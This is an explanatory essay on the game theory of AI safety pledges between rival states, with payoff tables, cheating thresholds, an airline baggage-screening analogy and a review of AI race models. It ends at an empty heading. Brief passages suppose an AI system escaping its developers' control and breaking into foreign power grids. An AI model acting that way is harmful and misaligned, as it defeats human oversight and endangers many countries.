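# Shared catastrophe risk and cheating on AI safety pledges

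## What the cheat risks and what the faithful state loses

Rival states that are building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can make safety pledges, in which they promise each other to test their AI systems, contain them, or keep them under human control. Unlike a promise to stop building AI, a safety pledge still lets a state get the technology, though somewhat later and at somewhat greater expense.

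Suppose two states pledge to run safety tests on their new AI systems, and one secretly skips the tests to deploy its system before its rival does. The system has a fault that the tests would have found. Its developers lose control of it, meaning they can no longer direct, correct or stop it, and the damage crosses borders. The state that cheated suffers badly, and so does the complier, the state that ran every test it had promised.

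Shared catastrophe risk seems to make AI safety pledges more likely to last. A government that expects to be among the victims of its own carelessness has a selfish reason to keep its word, even when nobody is watching. How strong that reason is depends on a few quantities, which simple arithmetic can identify. The arithmetic also separates two questions that people easily confuse: whether the prospect of a shared disaster stops a state from cheating, and how much the faithful state loses if its rival cheats anyway.

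### Why a state might cheat

A state cheats on a safety pledge, or "defects" in game theory, when it secretly skips the tests or safeguards it promised. Cheating is tempting because of the first-mover advantage, which is whatever a state gains by reaching a decisive AI capability before its rival. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the tradeoff for agreements between two major states or blocs. The state that defects becomes more likely to win the race, but both sides lose the risk reductions the agreement had brought. Those agreements restrain the race itself, but cheating on a testing pledge involves the same tradeoff because it also gives one state an advantage while endangering everyone.

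An AI disaster that threatens everybody could also harm the cheater, so some of the danger might deter it from cheating. In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the one who acts. For example, when a factory pollutes a river, the owner saves money while people downstream suffer the damage. An AI disaster would be only partly an externality, because some of the damage could fall on the state that built the system.

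Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a reason to expect that this part would be large. They argue against a United States race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. People who favor racing assume that such a system could overpower any military. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if it could, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. That seems right for a system that strong, but their argument is much weaker for less capable systems. For example, a program that escaped its developers' control and broke into foreign power grids could hurt many countries while doing little harm to the country that built it.

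### One pledge at three levels of danger

The following example uses invented numbers. Each state loses L = 100 in a catastrophe. Each untested system causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the other system, and a tested system never causes one. A state that keeps the pledge loses c = 8 in money and delay. If only one state cheats, it gains a lead worth g = 10, and the other state loses 10 by falling behind. If both cheat, neither gets ahead, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)². A second catastrophe adds no further loss.

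| What the two states do | Payoff | With the numbers put in |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | −c for each | −8 |
| One cheats alone: the cheater | g − pL | 10 − 100p |
| One cheats alone: the complier | −c − 10 − pL | −18 − 100p |
| Both cheat | −[1 − (1 − p)²]L for each | −100 × [1 − (1 − p)²] |

These are expected values, so a state that gets "−10" has taken a gamble that loses 10 on average. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest expected value, given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

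Take p = 0.1 first. In each cell State A's payoff comes before State B's.

| p = 0.1 | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | −8, −8 | −28, 0 |
| A cheats | 0, −28 | −19, −19 |

If B complies, A gets −8 by complying and 0 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets −28 by complying and −19 by cheating. A does better by cheating in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both cheat and get −19, although both would prefer the −8 they would get if both complied. *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* gives game theorists' names for the four payoffs: the temptation (here 0), the reward (−8), the punishment (−19) and the sucker's payoff (−28). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs rank in that order from best to worst.

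This table already includes the shared disaster. The lone cheater expects to lose 10 from its own unsafe system, but it cheats anyway because it saves 8 on testing and gains a lead worth 10, for a total gain of 18.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a table of the same shape for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. A lone racer gets 4, two states that hold back get 3 each, two racers get 2 each, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The table represents how people who favour racing see the situation, a view the paper disputes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful. In the pledge example the sizes matter too, because they are multiplied by probabilities.

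The unhappy result at −19 comes from invented numbers, but a similar one appears in a model of competing firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Players can see that a contest will hurt them on average and still have no better choice than to enter it.

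Now let p rise to 0.2, with everything else unchanged.

| p = 0.2 | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | −8, −8 | −38, −10 |
| A cheats | −10, −38 | −36, −36 |

If the other state complies, A now gets −8 by complying and −10 by cheating, so it is no longer tempted to cheat. If the other state cheats, A still does slightly better by cheating too, with −36 rather than −38. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice. It has two equilibria, one where both states comply and one where both cheat, and both are far better off complying.

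The good equilibrium is still not automatic, because each state has to choose without knowing what the other is doing in its laboratories. At p = 0.2, a state gains 2 by complying if its rival complies and loses 2 if its rival cheats, so it should comply only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be honest. At p = 0.19, the gain shrinks to 1 and the loss grows to about 2.6, so the state needs to be roughly 72% confident in its rival. Just past the point where the temptation disappears, a fairly small suspicion is enough to bring both sides back to cheating.

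Some heads of AI companies have described their own preferences this way. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question commits the speaker to nothing, the question was about pausing rather than testing, which demands less of a developer, and company heads do not speak for states. Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as one would expect in an assurance game between parties who cannot see into each other's laboratories.

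Katzke and Futerman think states face the same structure over superintelligence. If one reads the column player's payoff first, their illustrative table gives each state 10 when both hold back and 1 when both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. The gap between 10 and 2 reflects their view that even the winner would face war, loss of control, or the ruin of its own political system. A gap this wide makes holding back the better bet even for a state with little confidence that its rival will do the same, whereas the narrow gap in the pledge example requires considerable confidence.

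At p = 0.4 the picture changes again.

| p = 0.4 | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | −8, −8 | −58, −30 |
| A cheats | −30, −58 | −64, −64 |

Complying is now the best reply whatever the other side does. Game theorists call this a harmony game, and its only equilibrium is for both sides to comply. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* also classifies games by their equilibria. Joint cooperation is the only equilibrium in the harmony game, joint defection is the only one in the prisoner's dilemma, and both are equilibria in the stag hunt. A complier can still do very badly in a harmony game. Beside a cheater its payoff is now −58, far worse than it was at p = 0.1. It complies because cheating too would leave it even worse off, though that depends on how much danger a second unsafe system adds to the first.

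### The threshold for resisting the temptation

Whether a shared disaster removes the temptation to cheat depends on one comparison, between the two things a state can do when its rival is honest. Complying gives −c. Cheating gives g − pL. Complying is therefore the best reply to a complier when

pL > c + g.

The left side is the expected damage to the cheater from its own unsafe system, and the right side is its total gain from cheating, which is the saved cost of the tests plus the value of the lead. In the example the condition is 100p > 18, so there is no incentive to cheat once p is above 0.18.

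This formula doesn't include the complier's losses. A cheater that cares only about itself ignores both the 10 that the complier loses from the cheater's lead and the complier's share of the catastrophe.

The prize matters as much as the danger. If the lead were worth 40 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.18 to 0.48. If it were worth 92 or more, no probability of catastrophe would be high enough to deter cheating, because the prize and the saved costs together would equal or exceed L. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* identifies this kind of gamble, risking catastrophic damage for a decisive advantage, as a particular worry. It also proposes judging any agreement by how little the first state to break it would increase its probability of winning. In the example, this means keeping g low, and a designer of pledges can probably do more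 about g than about p.

Below about p = 0.04, the pledge is not worth having, because if both states cheat, each expects to lose less than the 8 it would lose by testing.

The p in the formula is also a belief. A government bases its choice on what its own engineers tell it about an untested system, and a government in a hurry is likely to hear that the system is fine. A state could cheat when the true risk is 0.3 because it believes the risk is 0.05.

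Other models show the same shift between games as danger rises. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Most of the factors Root adds, including the chance of a pre-emptive strike, make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds existential risks that accumulate, such as those from misuse or misalignment.

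*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a more detailed case. Two firms continuously choose how fast to develop their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, racing at full speed regardless is no longer an equilibrium. In one numerical case, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profit twice as strongly as the rival's progress lowers it. The middle range then runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1 per unit of model time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

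However, restraint in their middle range is more fragile than in the table for p = 0.2. When they let a firm hide its progress for a fixed time, restraint survives in the middle range only if that time is short. A firm there holds back because it fears its rival's response, and if it can hide for long enough, it gains its lead before the rival finds out. In the pledge example at p = 0.2, cheating against a complier is a bad choice even if the complier never finds out. This difference matters because the cheating in the opening scene was secret. A pledge that meets pL > c + g does not need quick detection to remove the temptation to cheat, though it may still need inspection to persuade each side that the other has made the same calculation.

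So nobody can tell which game two states are in from the subject of their promise. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that models AI safety risks as games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since a state usually gives up less by testing than by stopping. But the pledge in the example was a safe practice throughout, and changing only p produced three different games. The same applies to any promise between the United States and China.

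### Two losses that are easy to confuse

If the deterrent fails and the rival cheats, the complier's payoff at p = 0.2 is −38, instead of the −8 it would have had with an honest rival. Of the difference of 30, 20 is the complier's expected loss from the rival's unsafe system and 10 comes from falling behind.

The faithful state lost 2 by complying. To measure that loss, one has to hold the rival's behaviour fixed and compare the complier's outcome with the −36 it would have had if it had cheated too. A critic of the pledge might mistakenly treat the 30 as the loss from having been naive.

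The figure is so small because complying reduced the risk of catastrophe. The complier lost 8 by running tests and 10 by letting the rival get ahead, 18 in all. But the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one unsafe system in the world and 36% with two, so complying spared it an expected loss of 16.

| Chance p that an unsafe system causes a catastrophe | Loss from the rival's cheating | Of which shared risk | Of which the rival's lead | Loss from having complied |
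|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | −6 (a gain of 6) |

Across these three cases, as unsafe systems become more dangerous, a rival's cheating does the complier more harm, but the complier has less reason to regret keeping its own pledge.

A similar gap appears in the race that Fudenberg and Koh model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival, which races the whole time, catches up. The firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down is therefore not an equilibrium against such a rival, but it reduces the firm's earnings by only about 1.5%.

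If the two states had never signed a pledge and the rival had built the same untested system, the careful state would have faced the same expected loss of 20. A state therefore cannot escape this shared risk by refusing to sign or by withdrawing. Through the pledge, it can lose only the difference between how it fares by complying and how it would have fared otherwise.

The example assumes that both states prepare equally well in every case. But a state that trusted the pledge might neglect its defences, for example by not preparing its hospitals and power grid for an attack by someone else's AI system. It would then lose more than 100 in a catastrophe, and could fairly blame the extra loss on the pledge.

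### Harm that returns to the cheater

Everyone has an interest in preventing a global AI disaster, but it does not follow that anyone has an interest in keeping a pledge. Suppose the example changes in only one way, so that a catastrophe caused by one state's system harms only the other state. At p = 0.2, both states still get −8 if both comply. A lone cheater now gets +10, since it bears none of the damage, while the complier still gets −38. If both cheat, each suffers only from the other's system and gets −20, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma again. Raising p to 0.4 lowers the lone complier's payoff to −58 but leaves the lone cheater's at +10, so cheating on an honest rival yields 18 more than complying, however dangerous the systems become.

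An externality of this kind makes the world want a pledge badly and does nothing to hold the pledge together. What deters a self-interested cheater is its own share of the harm. If s stands for that share, measured against the full cost L, the condition for resisting the temptation becomes

s × pL > c + g.

The original example had s = 1. For honesty to be its best reply to an honest rival, the cheater must bear more than 90% of L at p = 0.2, or more than 45% at p = 0.4. Damage to third countries, however many, adds nothing to the left-hand side unless it also harms the cheater through trade, retaliation or a claim for compensation.

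*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that even a fully shared catastrophe fails to deter players from deploying first. In its model, two players race to deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything. Let π be the probability that the AGI is safe, V the value of winning, D the harm a catastrophe does to each player, and I the investment. The player who deploys first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the player who waits has an expected payoff of −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

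The algebra is right, but the result depends on what the waiting player gets. In Tan's model, a player who waits faces the same risk anyway, because the rival deploys instead. In the pledge example, a state that cheats on an honest rival raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to p, so the catastrophe term does not cancel. Tan is open about this difference: his game begins with the race already under way and treats the opponent's acceleration as given, whereas states deciding whether to keep a pledge may face an opponent who holds back. Even against a cheater, the catastrophe term would not cancel completely in the pledge example, because each untested system carries a separate risk.

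So Tan's result is best read as describing what happens once a state has stopped believing its rival's word. Katzke and Futerman give a numerical case. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of the system, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards a Chinese success as no better than a loss of control. Waiting is therefore twice as likely as building to lead to the worst outcome, so the United States builds, although it would share fully in the disaster. If it put the chance of China building below 10%, it would wait, even with the same fear of losing control.

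## Airline baggage screening: why a careful party stays exposed

A state that expects its rival to cheat still has to decide whether its own safety tests are worth running. Airlines face a similar decision about whether to screen luggage for bombs, which *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal 2002; published in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, 2003) models. An airline can search its own passengers' checked bags, but it rarely has time to search bags transferred from another airline's plane just before departure. Kunreuther and Heal call security "interdependent" when one party's risk depends on what others do as well as on its own precautions.

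Kunreuther and Heal's example is the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people. The trial court found that the suitcase with the bomb came from Malta, passed through Frankfurt and went onto the plane at London's Heathrow airport. It did not find out how the suitcase got aboard the flight from Malta, according to the American Society of International Law's *The Lockerbie Trial Verdict*. Kunreuther and Heal say nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow. That may be too simple, since the appeal judgment on the website of the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service has eighteen paragraphs on an X-ray procedure at Frankfurt. Still, no search at Pan Am's own check-in desks could have caught a bag that came in through another airline.

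### What a careless partner does to the value of screening

The model has two identical airlines, A and B. Each starts with income Y and decides whether to pay c per trip to screen the bags it checks in. An airline that doesn't screen has a chance p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a chance q of loading one that explodes on the other airline's plane after a transfer. Screening removes both risks but doesn't protect an airline from bags transferred from the other. An airline hit by one or two bombs loses L in total. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

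| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | Y − c, Y − c | Y − c − qL, Y − pL |
| A does not screen | Y − pL, Y − c − qL | Y − pL − (1 − p)qL for each |

If B screens, A gets Y − c by screening and Y − pL by not screening, so screening pays when

c < pL.

If B does not screen, A gets Y − c − qL by screening and Y − pL − (1 − p)qL by not screening. Screening then pays only when

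c < pL − pqL = p(1 − q)L.

The difference, pqL, comes from the cases in which A's own bags and B's bags would both have brought a bomb onto A's plane. In those cases, screening stops the bomb in A's bags, but B's bomb still destroys the plane, so A gains nothing from the money it spends on screening. Screening is therefore worth less to A when B's unscreened bags are more likely to bring a bomb onto A's plane.

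Kunreuther and Heal use p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. Screening reduces an airline's expected loss by 200 if its partner also screens, but by only 180 if the partner does not. Because screening costs 185, each airline wants to do whatever the other does. Each pays 185 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does. Changing only the cost of screening produces the same three games as in the AI example.

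| Cost of screening | An airline's best reply | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Screen, whatever the other does | Harmony game |
| 180 to 200 | Do what the other does | Assurance game |
| 200 to 280 | Don't screen, though both would gain if both did | Prisoner's dilemma |

These probabilities are far higher than any real airline's. A careless partner reduces the value of screening by the fraction q, which is 10% here. If q were one in a million per trip, the reduction would be a millionth, too little to change any airline's decision. So the model explains very well why a careful airline stays exposed, but much less well why a real airline would stop being careful. That would require a high chance of disaster, which some people expect from untested AI.

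How a careless partner affects the value of protection also depends on the kind of protection. El Al, the Israeli airline, was for a long time the only one that searched transferred bags as well as its own. With the numbers above, an airline that did this would save 200 if its partner screened and 280 if its partner did not, so a careless partner would make protection more valuable. A follow-up paper, *Interdependent Security: A General Model* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), puts vaccination in the same class, because a fully effective vaccine protects a person from everyone else's infections.

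Safety tests on a state's own AI systems do nothing to stop a rival's system, just as an airline's ordinary baggage screening does nothing to stop a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Preparing hospitals and power grids for an attack by any AI system is more like El Al's practice of screening transferred bags as well. A state that comes to suspect its rival of cheating may therefore have less reason to test and more reason to build defences.

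### How one party can tip the rest

When both outcomes are equilibria, a change by one party can move everyone from the bad one to the good one, which economists call tipping. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines and L = 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 would each pay 85 to screen, and airline 3 would pay 200. Airline 3 is the most dangerous because, if it doesn't screen, it has a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of the others, compared with 10% for airlines 1 and 2.

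At first no airline screens, because screening costs more than it saves. For airlines 1 and 2, it costs 85 each and saves only 63, since unscreened bags from the other airlines would still often destroy their planes. For airline 3, it costs 200 and saves only 162. Suppose a regulator makes airline 3 screen. Screening then saves airlines 1 and 2 at least 90 each, so both start screening voluntarily. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each, and airline 3's fall from 352 to 200.

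Airlines 1 and 2 could also pay airline 3 to screen. Airline 3 would lose 38 by switching alone, because it would spend 200 to save 162, but its switch would save each of the others 348. More generally, Heal and Kunreuther show that the smallest group able to tip the rest consists of the parties that do the most harm to others, and that persuading this group is the cheapest way to get everyone to invest.

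Even with only two states, one state's choice can change the other's best reply. In the pledge example at p = 0.2, suppose both states are cheating and each gets −36. If State A starts testing and State B can see it, B's best reply becomes testing too. A then gets −8 if B follows and −38 if B doesn't. Going first therefore risks a loss of 2 for a possible gain of 28, which is worthwhile if A thinks B is more than about 7% likely to follow.

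This only works if B can see the tests, because a state that tests in secret gives its rival no reason to change. It also fails below p = 0.18, where B's best reply to an honest state is to cheat. In that range the payoffs have to change, for example through a fine, a subsidy or liability for the damage.

Kunreuther and Heal calculate that, under liability, an airline with a careful partner would screen whenever c was below (p + q)L, because it would have to pay for other airlines' planes destroyed by its bags as well as for its own. But they doubt that courts could apply such a rule cheaply. After Lockerbie, experts needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had held the bomb and where that bag had come from.

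### The best reply to a cheater in the AI example

In the pledge example, one state's disaster strikes both states, so the chance of being hurt by the rival's untested system equals the chance of being hurt by one's own. Putting q = p into the airline formula gives p(1 − p)L as the value of a state's own tests when its rival cheats. Against this stands the 18 that the state gives up by testing and falling behind. Complying is therefore the best reply to a cheater when

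100p(1 − p) > 18,

which holds for p between about 0.235 and 0.765.

| Chance p that an untested system causes a catastrophe | Value of own tests if the rival complies | Value of own tests if the rival cheats | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.2 | 20 | 16 | Assurance game |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | Harmony game |
| 0.8 | 80 | 16 | Assurance game |

The value to a state of testing when its rival cheats rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. At p = 0.8, the rival's untested system alone brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a second untested system raises it to 96%. Testing would therefore spare the state only 16 points of risk, which are worth less than the 18 points it would give up by testing.

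Even in this upper range, this kind of fatalism makes sense only for a state that is almost certain its rival is cheating. At p = 0.8, complying beside a cheater leaves a state 2 worse off than cheating too, while cheating on an honest rival leaves it 62 worse off than complying. It should therefore comply if it sees even a 4% chance that its rival is honest, compared with more than 50% at p = 0.2.

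The value of the lead matters more. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, complying can be the best reply to a cheater only if it means giving up less than a quarter of L. Suppose the state that took the lead gained 40 and the other state lost 40. A state would then give up 48 by complying. A high enough p would still deter it from cheating on an honest rival, but no value of p would make it worthwhile to comply if its rival cheated.

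### Where the airline analogy fails

A suitcase bomb explodes once, on one plane. With Kunreuther and Heal's numbers, a third of the bombs that a careless airline lets through destroy its partner's planes, and the careless airline has no selfish reason to worry about those. An AI catastrophe, however, could strike both states at once. To see what difference this makes, suppose each untested system's disaster struck only one state and was equally likely to strike either.

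| | Value of own tests if the rival complies | Value of own tests if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4, disaster strikes one state | 20 | 16 |
| p = 0.4, disaster strikes both | 40 | 24 |
| p = 0.8, disaster strikes one state | 40 | 24 |
| p = 0.8, disaster strikes both | 80 | 16 |

Sharing the disaster always gives a state more reason to be honest when its rival is honest. When the rival cheats, sharing raises the value of testing above its cost of 18 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.8, sharing lowers the value of testing, because the rival's failure is so likely to harm the careful state anyway.

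Kunreuther and Heal give two other examples that are closer to AI. The first is a computer virus, which can infect every machine on a network without losing strength. In their network model, the value of protecting one computer falls towards zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. The second is bankruptcy. A single trader in the Singapore branch of Barings, a British bank, ruined the whole firm, including its careful departments. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on the same externality to argue that firms deciding separately will spend too little on protection when they use AI agents in finance.

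The pledge example behaves like the airline network if more states join. With two cheating rivals instead of one, a state's own tests are worth 100p(1 − p)², which is never more than about 15. If a state still had to give up 18 to comply, complying would not be its best reply at any level of danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each competitor races harder when there are more of them, in a model where each AI laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

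Airlines can also refuse bags from a carrier that doesn't screen, and Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could organise this. A state can't keep out a disaster that starts in its rival's laboratories. Terrorists also look for weak targets, so as more airlines start screening, those that still don't become more likely to be attacked. Heal and Kunreuther show that this makes tipping easier. An AI system that escapes control by accident would not seek out the state with the worst tests, so the last cheater would not face the same growing pressure to comply.

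The formula p(1 − p)L also assumes that two untested systems fail independently. If they shared a design flaw, the second might add little danger. In the race that Fudenberg and Koh model, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm's capability. A trailing firm therefore adds no danger by racing, and in their restrained equilibrium it races until it catches up. A model from the research organisation RAND likewise assumes that one unsafe state creates the whole risk. Once its rival had cheated, a state's own tests would not reduce the risk, so complying would never be its best reply, however terrible the disaster.

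## The first AI race model: when a shared disaster fails to deter

In the pledge example, a state loses 10 if it falls behind and 100 in a catastrophe. A government that saw defeat by its rival as a catastrophe in itself would use very different numbers, and a shared disaster might then not deter it at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman allow for this in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), an early formal model of a race to build AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it as an article in 2016.

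### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), and each chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level alone then determines the chance of disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%.

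| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever built it | 0 |

The variable e, for "enmity", measures how bad a rival's safe win is to a team. At e = 0, a team does not care who builds the AI. At e = 1, or full enmity, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

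Every team gets 0 in a disaster, so the team that causes one bears as much of the harm as anyone. This should favour caution, by the earlier reasoning about a cheater's own share of the harm.

### The same lead at two levels of enmity

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and Team A is 0.2 ahead of Team B. If both choose complete safety, A wins and there is no disaster.

At full enmity, B gets 0 from this outcome, the same as it would get from a disaster. If B cuts its safety level to just under 0.8, it overtakes A and has almost an 80% chance of a payoff of 1. A can retake the lead by cutting its own safety slightly, and then B cuts again. B gains from every cut that puts it in front, so the process stops only when B's safety level reaches 0. A then wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

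Now let e be 0.25. The two teams again cut safety, but they stop much sooner. Once A's safety level is down to 0.8, B's expected payoff from letting A win is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. To overtake A, B would have to cut its own safety level to 0.6, which would give it the same expected payoff. B therefore has no reason to cut further, and the chance of disaster stays at 20%. If e were 0.2 or less, A could choose complete safety without B trying to overtake it.

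The disaster is equally bad for B in both cases. But at full enmity, losing already gives B the worst possible payoff, so it has nothing to lose by risking a disaster.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues work out the equilibrium under three alternative assumptions about what the teams know. When every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by e, capped at 1, as in the example.

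When no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, where n is the number of teams, and the cut raises the chance of disaster in each of those wins by x. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

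When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger throughout this table. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, so that skill matters much more than risk-taking. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

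Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. That would be a problem for a safety pledge, because inspectors might reveal how capable each side is. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model, finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can also reduce competition, when states turn out to be far apart. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms push the technology further into danger when they learn of each other's progress late. Their firms can respond to each other over time, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose once. A pledge that lasts for years is probably more like the firms' race.

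### A pledge between two such teams

The 2013 model contains no pledge, but one is easy to add. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, µ is 1, and they promise each other complete safety. If one team secretly cuts its safety level to 0.8, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 68%, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 13.6%.

| Expected payoff | Full enmity (e = 1) | Low enmity (e = 0.1) |
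|---|---|---|
| Each team, if both comply | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The lone cheater | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| The complier beside it | 0.32 | 0.81 |

At full enmity, a team gains by cheating, although it would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone. Without a pledge, both teams would choose a safety level of 0.5 and have an expected utility of only 0.25 each. So both badly want the pledge but are tempted to break it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At low enmity, cheating leaves a team worse off, because it gives up an almost certain good outcome for a better chance of winning itself.

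With two teams, a team gains from at least a small cut in safety when e is above 0.5. With five teams, the threshold is 0.2, because each team is less likely to win without cutting safety.

Enmity also changes why the complier suffers when its rival cheats. At full enmity, the complier loses 0.18, all of it from its lower chance of winning, because a disaster is no worse for it than losing to the rival. At low enmity, it loses 0.14, about 0.12 of which comes from the shared risk of disaster.

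### When only the risk-taker pays

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which the harm falls only on the team that takes the risk. Teams compete over many rounds for one large prize, with smaller earnings along the way. An unsafe team works faster and saves the cost of precautions, but a setback may wipe out its gains, while a safe rival keeps what it has earned.

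Suppose unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is near enough to outweigh the smaller earnings. Han and colleagues average payoffs over time, so a prize won sooner is worth more. If a team that wins alone at the safe speed gets 1, two safe teams get 0.5 each. Two unsafe teams get 0.75 each if they avoid a setback. An unsafe team racing a safe one gets 1.5 if it avoids a setback, and the safe team gets almost nothing.

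If the risk of a setback is below a third, both teams do better when both are unsafe, so a pledge would be pointless. Between a third and two thirds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above two thirds, it is an assurance game, because a setback is likely enough that complying is the best reply to a complier. But when Han and colleagues simulate a population of players who copy whoever is doing well, unsafe behaviour keeps its advantage until the risk reaches about 78%. So between 67% and 78%, unsafe behaviour still tends to spread even though complying is the best reply to a complier.

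*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same payoffs and finds less unsafe behaviour in networks where a few players compete with many others, but this is little help when only two states are racing.

Modellers still assume a personal setback, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In the second paper's race, a safe company expects a payoff of 59 against another safe company, while a lone unsafe company expects 121.6 if it escapes the setback. If every company is either always safe or always unsafe, all companies being safe is an equilibrium only when the risk of a setback is at least about 51.5%. All companies being unsafe stops being an equilibrium above about 92%.

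Han and colleagues also model shared harm, where a setback destroys some or all of the safe rival's gains as well. In a short race this changes almost nothing, because a safe team that has lost the prize has little left to lose. In a very long race it makes unsafe behaviour more common. For example, a team might start out safe and then copy its rival's last move. With a benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and no chance of detection, this strategy has the advantage over always acting unsafely once the risk of a setback passes 25%, if setbacks harm only the team that causes them. If the safe team loses everything too, the risk has to pass 50%.

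When harm is shared in this way, a careless team's disaster also hurts another team, but the careless team loses no more than before. Being careful therefore protects a team less, and the temptation to be careless is as strong as before. Han and colleagues regard some of the extra risk-taking as an improvement, because in their long race everyone gains from faster development when the risk is low. The extra risk-taking would be bad for a pledge about serious dangers.

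### Would states choose ruin over defeat?

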